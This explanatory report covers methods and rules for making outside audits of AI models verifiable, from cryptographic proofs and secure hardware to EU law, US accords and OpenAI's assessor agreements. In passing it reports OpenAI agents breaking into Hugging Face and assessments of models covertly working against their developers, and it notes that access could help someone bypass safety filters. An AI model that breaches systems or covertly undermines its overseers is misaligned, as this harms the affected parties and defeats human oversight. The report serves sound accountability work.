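If the auditor plans to publish only 40 of the items, she should hash each item separately, adding a long random string to it first. Otherwise someone could guess a short item and check the guess by hashing it. The result is called a commitment, c = Hash(m ‖ r), where m is the item, r is the random string and ‖ means joined end to end. When she reveals m, she also reveals r.

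An auditor can hash her logs without anyone's cooperation and at almost no cost. A hash proves that a file existed in a certain form by a certain date, but not that the log is genuine, since she could invent a log and hash it the same day. It also doesn't show whether she left out unfavourable runs, because she could run the audit ten times, hash all ten logs and reveal only one. Registering the number of runs in advance makes this harder, though she could still run tests before registering.

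### Notarised connections

Even a complete recording of an encrypted connection doesn't prove what the server sent. Once the connection is open, the customer's program holds the same secret keys as the server, so the customer could have used them to encrypt a fake reply.

A protocol called TLSNotary closes this gap by splitting the customer's session keys between her and a third party, the notary. Neither can complete the session alone, and only the customer can read the text. The notary signs a commitment to the transcript, and the customer can later reveal parts of it and hide others, such as her API key. The connection looks ordinary to the server, as *A Comprehensive Review of TLSNotary Protocol* (2024) explains, so the provider doesn't have to agree to the process or know about it.

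*VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) measured the delay that notarising adds. A short exchange with Claude Haiku 4.5 took 1.8 seconds directly and 2.5 seconds with a notary. By the 32nd turn of a conversation, a notarised exchange took 6.6 seconds, because the program resends the whole conversation each time. The fraud audit consists of single requests, so notarising all 2,031 attempts would add about 22 minutes if they were similarly short. Long replies are more of a problem, because the public notary in these tests allowed 16 kilobytes of incoming data per session, and a reply of 4,000 tokens would use about that much.

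Readers have to trust the notary not to collude with the auditor, so the auditor shouldn't run the notary herself. The notary's signature also authenticates only the server at the other end of the connection. Grigor and colleagues reached GPT-4o through a reseller, and a notarised transcript of that connection would prove what the reseller sent, not what OpenAI sent. It also wouldn't show which model wrote the text. Grigor and colleagues acknowledge that the person running the software can still withhold results.

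### Receipts signed by the provider

The provider could also sign the exchange itself. *AEX* (Guan, 2026) proposes extending existing APIs so that the provider's software hashes the request and the reply, signs the two hashes together and attaches the signature to the reply. Anyone with the provider's public key can check the signature.

Many replies arrive in pieces, so the software combines the hash of each piece with a running hash of everything before it. A missing or reordered piece then changes the final hash. The software can also sign checkpoints partway through a reply. In the fraud audit, these would let the auditor prove how much of a scam email had reached her before the output filter stopped it. Intermediaries can add signed records of their own changes, so if a service like OpenRouter filled in a missing temperature setting, the receipt could show that.

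Guan tested the design on a single computer with a simulator in place of a model. Checking a receipt took a median of 0.5 to 1.5 milliseconds, depending on the type of receipt, so speed is unlikely to be the obstacle. A receipt doesn't prove which weights the provider used or rule out a hidden system prompt.

Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, rejects receipts signed by the provider because the provider is the party under suspicion. That's a good objection when readers doubt the provider, but signed receipts are still useful if the provider doubts the auditor. For example, if the provider signed a scam email as its model's output, it can hardly claim that the auditor wrote it.

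### Secure hardware

Some processors can run a program in a sealed area that the computer's owner can't read or alter. The chip hashes the program as it loads and signs the hash with a key that never leaves the chip, producing a signed statement called an attestation. If the program also hashes the model's weights and includes that hash in the attestation, customers can check that the weights are the ones the provider announced.

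Cai and colleagues, who favour this remedy for model substitution, ran Llama 3 8B on an Nvidia H100, a data-centre GPU, with and without the protection. The protection reduced output by 2.9% with 64 simultaneous requests, from 971 to 943 tokens per second, and by 15% with one request at a time.

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) puts the whole audit inside the sealed area. The provider loads encrypted weights and the auditor loads encrypted test code and items, so neither sees the other's secrets. The hardware runs the test and signs the result along with hashes of the model, the code and the items. When members of the public later use the model, they receive an attestation that it has the same hash, which shows that it is the model that was audited.

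The prototype was slow because its sealed area had no GPU. It ran a compressed Llama 3.1 8B at 1.8 tokens per second, compared with 202 for the uncompressed model on a GPU. At those speeds, 2,000 replies of 500 tokens each would take six days instead of an hour and a half. The cost per token was 48 times as high. The paper's own figure of 21.7 times is for an ordinary processor without the sealed area. Schnabl and colleagues expect roughly fivefold overhead with GPUs that support attestation.

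The compressed model also answered 51.4% of general knowledge questions correctly, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed one. The hardware can attest that the compressed model came from the uncompressed one, but a failure rate measured on the compressed model may still be wrong for the original.

With secure hardware, testers have to trust the chip maker instead of the provider, and researchers have broken the protection on some chips. The provider has to buy suitable processors and rebuild part of its service around them. It also has to let outsiders inspect the serving software, because otherwise the attestation identifies a program whose behaviour only the provider knows.

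### Checking a random sample of replies

*IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) avoids the computation needed to prove every reply. The provider first publishes a commitment to the full-precision model. While serving customers, its software records the scores used to choose each token and sends a commitment to that record with the reply.

The auditor sends requests that look like anyone else's. After receiving a reply, she identifies herself and demands a proof for it. The provider must then recompute the scores with the full-precision model and prove how much they differ from the recorded ones. Rounding causes mostly tiny differences, while a compressed or smaller model causes many more large ones. The provider can't adjust the record because the auditor already has the commitment to it.

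Even a weak check can catch large-scale cheating. If a provider cheats on 10% of requests and the check detects 1% of the cheating, each audited request has a one in 1,000 chance of exposing it, so auditing about 3,000 requests gives a 95% chance of detection. In tests on models with up to 70 billion parameters, the check detected 42% to 99% of replies from a smaller model and 1.3% to 10.3% of those from an 8-bit version. Guo and colleagues estimate that it wrongly flags fewer than one honest reply in 100,000, but they extrapolated this figure from tests on only a few thousand replies, which produced no false alarms.

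Keeping the records slowed the service by 0.3% to 1.0%, while each proof took 400 to 900 times as long as generating the reply. The prototype computed its proofs in a sealed area of an Intel processor, so anyone relying on the proofs would have to trust Intel, even though the method needs no trusted hardware according to the abstract.

This method answers the reader's worry only if the provider can't recognise the auditor, and sending 2,000 requests for help with fraud would make her easy to recognise. She would need to mix in ordinary requests, preferably from other accounts, and demand proofs for those too. She would also have to act quickly, because the provider can delete its records after a set time.

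### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a calculation gave a certain result without revealing the secret numbers in it. The provider publishes a commitment to its weights and attaches to each reply a proof that those weights produced it. Customers can check the proof on an ordinary computer without seeing the weights or trusting a chip maker.

Until recently, such proofs were far too slow for large models. One system, zkLLM, took 388 seconds to prove a single run of Llama 2 7B, according to *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026). Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that another system took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from Llama 4 Maverick.

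In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, which processes about 110 tokens per second for the same model on one GPU. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) presented a second fast system that month. Most of the FlashProve figures in the table come from Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026).

| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model tested | 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion active per token | 32 billion parameters |
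| Longest text | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| Time compared with running the model | 72 to 94 times | 41 to 50 times |
| Size of one proof | 19 MB for 1,024 tokens | 141 MB for 4,096 tokens |
| Time to check it on one processor core | 21 seconds | 19 seconds |
| Covers random sampling | No | Yes, from a fixed seed |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No |

The two time ratios aren't directly comparable because they use different serving software as the baseline. Sable's proofs reveal some values from the calculation, so it is not a zero-knowledge system. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak a closed model's weights, and recommends Sable for auditors of open models. Proofs for 2,000 requests of 4,096 tokens each would cost $128, at 6.4 cents per request.

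An auditor should check whether a proof covers the end of the reply. According to Solberg, FlashProve accepts a truncated reply as a valid shorter one. A dishonest auditor could therefore remove a closing warning and still have a valid proof. Sable's proof includes the rule that determines when the model stops.

The largest obstacle is that both systems prove a version of the model that calculates with whole numbers, while commercial services use floating-point numbers. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that Anthropic scored 192 ordinary replies against the whole-number version, and every reply contained at least one token that wasn't that version's most probable choice. An honest provider therefore couldn't use exact proofs for replies its normal service had already produced. It would have to serve customers the whole-number version, and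 an audit of the normal service might not apply to that version.

Song's system is designed to prove the floating-point calculation itself by checking random pieces of it and allowing for rounding. But at its default settings, a provider could replace just under half of the tokens in every reply and still pass. The main demonstration used a model with only 0.6 billion parameters and took 450 seconds of GPU time.

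### Genuine records of a poor test

The 10% compliance rate in the fraud audit could be wrong even if all 2,000 replies came with valid proofs. The grader might have marked refusals as compliance, and secure hardware would not detect this because it can attest only that a particular grader ran. The requests might also be unlike anything real criminals ask.

Proofs don't prevent selective reporting either. An auditor who tried 20 system prompts and published only the run with the most failures could attach a valid proof to every reply in it. To rule this out, readers need to know how many requests she sent. The provider's billing records could show that her account sent 2,031 requests rather than 40,000, but they would miss any sent from a second account. It's safer to have another organisation, such as the university that holds the unused items, run the test once and publish everything.

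### What auditors can use today

| Method | Can it show that the auditor didn't invent a reply? | Can it show that the public gets the same model? | Provider's help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hashes | No | No | None |
| Notarised connections | Yes, if the notary is honest | No | None |
| Signed receipts | Yes | No | Signs every reply |
| Secure hardware | Yes | Yes, if customers check their attestations too | Changes its hardware and software |
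| Sampled checks | Only for replies with a proof | Yes, if it can't recognise the auditor | Keeps records and proves a sample |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Yes | Yes, if customers' replies carry proofs too | Proves every reply |

Auditors of commercial models can already use hashes and notarised connections, because neither depends on the provider. The other methods are still mostly research. AEX has run only on a simulator, and the tests of secure hardware and sampled checks used open models that the researchers hosted themselves. Cai and colleagues say the main barrier to attestation is getting providers to adopt it. Anthropic has announced no plan to add FlashProve to its commercial services. UA.News' *Anthropic develops FlashProve to verify AI responses*, relaying a TechCrunch report, adds that no other laboratory currently plans to use it. An auditor should still ask the provider whether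 it offers receipts or attestations for the endpoint she is testing, and record the answer in the test unit.

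## What laws, standards and contracts require of outside auditors

An auditor can ask a provider for receipts or attestations, but she rarely has a right to them. In the fraud audit, her only agreement with the provider is the terms of service she accepted when she opened her account, and they may forbid the audit. Such terms commonly prohibit customers from requesting harmful content or trying to get around safety measures. When the provider's staff see 2,000 requests for help with fraud from one account, they can't easily tell whether the customer is an auditor or a criminal.

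Providers usually enforce their terms by suspending accounts. *A Coin Flip for Safety* reported frequent suspensions just for sending harmful replies to hosted graders. A suspension also leaves the sample incomplete. If the auditor has grouped her requests by type of fraud and loses her account after 900 of them, she has no data on the types she hadn't reached. Sending the requests in random order reduces this problem. Opening a second account to finish the job may break the terms again.

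Even a tolerant provider limits how fast customers can send requests and charges for each one. If the limit is 50 requests a minute and the price is $25 per million output tokens, 2,000 replies of 4,000 tokens each would take at least 40 minutes and cost $200. Forecasting rare failures can require 100,000 requests, which would take at least 33 hours and cost $10,000 for replies of the same length.

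### Safe harbours and flaw reports

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Shayne Longpre and colleagues, 2024) asks AI companies to protect people who test their models in good faith. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue researchers who follow its disclosure rules. A technical safe harbour would protect their accounts from suspension, since a company can end a project by closing an account even if it never sues. To stop criminals from posing as researchers, the paper suggests that companies let independent bodies such as universities vet applicants.

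A 2023 version of OpenAI's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy* offers legal protection to people who look for security holes. OpenAI promises not to take legal action over accidental violations of the policy, treats the research as authorised under the US law against computer hacking, and waives any of its terms that would interfere with the research. In return, researchers must test only the systems the policy covers and promptly report what they find. They must also keep the details confidential until OpenAI authorises their release, which it aims to do within 90 days.

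These rules suit a flaw that exposes customers' data better than they suit the fraud audit. If OpenAI treated a model's compliance with fraud requests as a vulnerability, the auditor couldn't give her full test unit to a second auditor until the company agreed. A 90-day wait could also take up the whole notice period before a provider retires a model.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes a standard flaw report that would make problems easier to submit, reproduce and prioritize. It also calls for providers to accept reports about a broad range of flaws. It recommends a shared system for distributing reports, since a prompt that works against one company's model may work against others.

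A standard report works well for a single bad response, provided it includes the number of tries. When an auditor reports that the model wrote a scam email but leaves that number out, an engineer at the provider may send the same request once, get a refusal and close the case, even if the model complies one time in ten.

In January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) was still recommending that policymakers and developers create safe harbours for auditors who follow established good practice. It recommended limiting this protection so that victims of real harm would still have someone to hold liable.

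### The European Commission's right to test

The EU's AI Act creates a legal right to test a provider's model, and it belongs to the European Commission. The right comes from Article 92, which has applied since 2 August 2026, according to Future of Life Institute's *Article 92*. The text in RGPD's *Power to conduct evaluations* allows the AI Office, the Commission's supervisor for general-purpose models, to evaluate a model in two situations:

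- The information that the provider has supplied isn't enough to judge whether it complies with the Act.
- The Office is investigating systemic risks, which are risks serious enough to affect the EU as a whole. A formal alert from the Act's scientific panel can prompt such an investigation.

The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the testing. Blue Note Logic's *Power to conduct evaluations* reproduces the paragraphs that let the Commission request access through an API or other technical means, including the source code. Each request must state its legal basis, its reasons, a deadline and the fines for failing to provide access. Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

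Ordinary rate limits could make a large official test impractical. The European Commission's Implementing Regulation 2026/1755 therefore allows an access decision to set minimum requirements for latency (the delay before a reply) and throughput (how many requests the system handles in a given time). The decision must specify the technical means, the tools and the time limit, and the access must be appropriate to the evaluation's purpose.

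The regulation entered into force on 10 August 2026. Its other subjects include the selection of experts and the protection of confidential information (Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*). When the draft appeared in March, the law firm CMS noted that the potential access powers were broad and came with detailed rights of defence (CMS's *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026)).

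Article 92 gives universities and newspapers no right to query a model, and it doesn't require the Commission to publish a test that others could rerun. But if an uninvited auditor's findings led the scientific panel to issue an alert, the Commission could repeat her test with access that she could not get herself.

### Reproducibility in the EU Code of Practice

The EU's 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for providers to show that they comply with the AI Act. It asks signatories to make their evaluations of systemic risks internally valid, externally valid and reproducible. A result is internally valid if it is true of the test as run and doesn't come from, say, a broken grader. It is externally valid if it also holds outside the test. It is reproducible if other people can get consistent results from the same data, code and conditions.

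The Code therefore goes further than Article 92, but it doesn't require that members of the public be able to reproduce a result. Signatories send their detailed reports to the Commission and publish summaries only where these are needed to assess or reduce a risk. A provider could meet the standard with a test that ordinary API customers never see.

Under the Code, outside evaluators should get "appropriate" access. Charnock and colleagues point out that this can mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative, but that the Code does not define what any of those would include. They designed their three access levels to supply that detail.

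The Code is more exact about time, with a minimum of 20 business days for most evaluations. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their short access doesn't establish a breach, because the Code allows shorter evaluations and the Commission could not enforce the Act's rules on these models until August 2026. But a tester who has one week and finds a fault in her harness on the fourth day has little time to rerun her tests.

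The Code asks signatories to give some independent evaluators free access to monitor a model after its release. Signatories also agree not to retaliate against these evaluators for testing or publishing, as long as the evaluators follow certain rules, such as the provider's disclosure policy. This resembles the safe harbour that Longpre and colleagues proposed, but it covers only evaluators the provider has accepted.

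### Conditions for invited auditors

AEF-1, a 2025 standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, sets minimum conditions for an outside evaluator's independence, access and transparency. The Forum is a group of organisations that test models. According to Charnock and colleagues, the standard requires enough technical access to assess the characteristics being evaluated. An auditor measuring how often an endpoint complies with fraud requests could meet that condition with an API key, while one looking for hidden abilities might need to fine-tune the model. The condition ensures that the first evaluator can support her claim, but a second evaluator would also need access in order to check it.

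Brundage and colleagues have a more ambitious goal. They want auditors to examine whole companies, including their security, their internal use of AI and the way they make decisions about safety. They define four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit can justify:

| Level | What it involves | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on the company's information; mostly about one system | The best current practice; proposed as a baseline for all frontier developers |
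| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, a view of risks across the company | Proposed as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Takes still fewer of the company's assurances for granted | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

Their main argument for non-public access is that published information rarely shows how a company ran its tests, whether the results apply more widely, or whether anyone softened or withheld bad news. A company can also cause harm with a model it uses only internally, which no customer can query. Publishing everything wouldn't solve the problem, because some details would help attackers or competitors and others need an expert to interpret them. Financial auditors handle this by reading confidential records and publishing a conclusion.

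Many of the paper's contributors work for METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and other organisations that assess AI companies, and stand to gain if such audits become normal. But the paper also proposes constraints on them, such as disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods before moving between auditing and industry, and a body that could revoke an auditor's accreditation.

Brundage and colleagues ask for audit procedures that are automated, transparent and reproducible "wherever feasible". Under their proposal, boards, executives and sometimes regulators would get the full report, and other readers might get an edited one. A later auditor with similar access could repeat the work, but most readers would have to trust the first auditor.

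The proposal still leaves a role for testing through the API. Each finding would include the conditions under which it holds and would lapse when they changed. Continuous automated checks would track the fast-changing parts of the system, including the API's behaviour. An auditor who reruns her fraud items every month is doing this on a small scale, and could warn readers when an older, deeper audit no longer describes the endpoint.

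### The providers' case for limits

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies that develop advanced models, described its members' approach in a 2025 report. The report says assessors should receive only the information they need, and companies should protect secrets such as weights and training data. Assessors must also show they can handle sensitive material before they receive it.

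The security concern is reasonable. Charnock and colleagues, who favour more access, explain that someone who can fine-tune a model and study its safety filters could learn to bypass those filters. Log-probabilities can reveal details of a model's architecture, and an evaluator who works for several companies could unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Companies can reduce these risks with temporary accounts, supervised reading rooms and interfaces that let auditors analyse a model without copying it. These measures take staff time, the companies' other main objection, but standard terms and a single contact person would reduce the work.

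The Forum supports replication, which in its report means rerunning a developer's evaluation. It says replication can expose coding errors, biased scoring and sensitivity to small prompt changes. But it warns that testers may be unable to reproduce a result perfectly if the method depends on trade secrets or on infrastructure the developer can't safely share. Even finding a nearly identical version of the model can be difficult.

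The Forum also lists nondeterminism as a limit on replication, but testers can allow for it by repeating tests and setting a margin in advance. A larger problem is the common practice, described in the report, of rerunning only the tests whose results raise concerns. The new results will tend to look better even if nothing has changed, as happens when testers rerun only the published failures of an audit.

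OpenAI's playbook for outside evaluators lists what they should report, subject to security and confidentiality. The list includes the claim, the kinds of tasks, the tested system and its safeguards, the budget, the methods used to draw out the model's abilities, and the checks for misleading results. With this information, a reader could judge whether the conclusion follows from the test. To rerun the test, they would also need the test items, the code and the exact settings, which the list doesn't explicitly include.

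Invited testers also often use an API, but a different one from customers. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR the final model, a "railfree" version and access to raw reasoning, all through an API. An outsider with METR's tasks could repeat the test on the public endpoint, but not on the railfree version.

### Voluntary testing in the United States

US federal policy in 2026 has relied on voluntary cooperation. An executive order that President Trump signed in June encourages developers to give the government and certain operators of critical infrastructure access to advanced models for 30 days before release. Earlier drafts asked for 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

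The government then wrote a framework for reviewing these models and kept it private. Nolan (2026) reported in *Fortune* that smaller AI companies were unhappy, and that critics feared the secret rules would give some firms a head start. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups asked Trump to release the framework. As long as the criteria stay secret, outsiders can't repeat the government's review or tell what a model had to do to pass it.

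On 29 September, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It sets out four layers of control, which Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
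3. An independent auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors.

The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it morally binding. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* explains that the accord sets no penalties and no technical standards for what an auditor must test. Each company can choose its own auditor, who needs no government licence. Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* presents this flexibility as an advantage, and mentions the argument that the Federal Trade Commission could punish a company for breaking a public promise. But the promise is so general that a company might keep it with a short review by an auditor it likes.

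The third layer is a promise of access for one chosen auditor, and the reports go to the board. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes the four commitments, and none of them mentions publishing a result or letting anyone else check it. The companies did agree to keep developing standards together and accepted that it may make sense to turn these steps into law.

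The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed a proposed federal framework that would require NIST's AI centre to evaluate a model before its release. The centre couldn't block the release, and the developer could go ahead if the centre missed a deadline, so a centre with too few staff would hardly constrain developers. The institute also questioned the framework's reliance on a new industry of private assessors. There are only about five leading developers, so government testers might be faster and more independent.

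Government testers would also have advantages that private ones lack. In its blueprint for a federal framework, OpenAI mentions access to classified intelligence and secure computing environments. But outsiders could not reproduce a test that relied on classified material.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, as passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks. When they release a new model, they must also report the extent to which outside evaluators were involved in assessing catastrophic risks. A developer can comply by disclosing that no outsider took part, so the law requires neither an independent audit nor results that others can reproduce.

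ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California also sued OpenAI after the company's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Attorney General Rob Bonta said the break-in was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". A lawsuit can force a company to hand over records that no auditor would see, but usually only after something has gone wrong.

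### OpenAI's four outside assessors

Two METR staff members and a researcher from another nonprofit went to OpenAI's offices to investigate the Hugging Face breach. According to Mother Jones, they had six days there over three visits, and so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose output was often wrong or overconfident. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's systems.

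On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms at length.

| Assessor | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | Narrower than METR had proposed; a second assessment, of monitoring, still needs agreement |
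| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more intended in 2027; no public results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Model internals during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some findings published |

This is much deeper access than an API customer has, since it can include unreleased models, training data and conversations with researchers. But critics measured it against Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that no assessor could read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed free to talk to employees (Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)). She argued that employees help outsiders find their blind spots. In many cases OpenAI also approves the members of the assessment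 teams, Mother Jones reports. (Its parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright.)

Tomek Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for two of the Hugging Face investigators before the company fired him. He called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI was quietly abandoning. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list.

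Thezvi welcomed the agreements as a first step but noted that none of the assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. OpenAI presents the programme as supporting its commitments under the accord, but the accord's third layer describes something close to an independent check of those practices.

The rules on publication matter most for anyone who wants to check the results. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it can't request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

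Readers of such a report can at least learn that evidence is missing. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), based on access to internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, uses a similar safeguard. It states that the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

Apollo's reports will describe its methods, but an outsider couldn't rerun tests on private training checkpoints. A second assessor could do so only if OpenAI preserved the checkpoints and data and granted similar access. Independent replication would be easier if the agreements reserved that access for a second team from the start.
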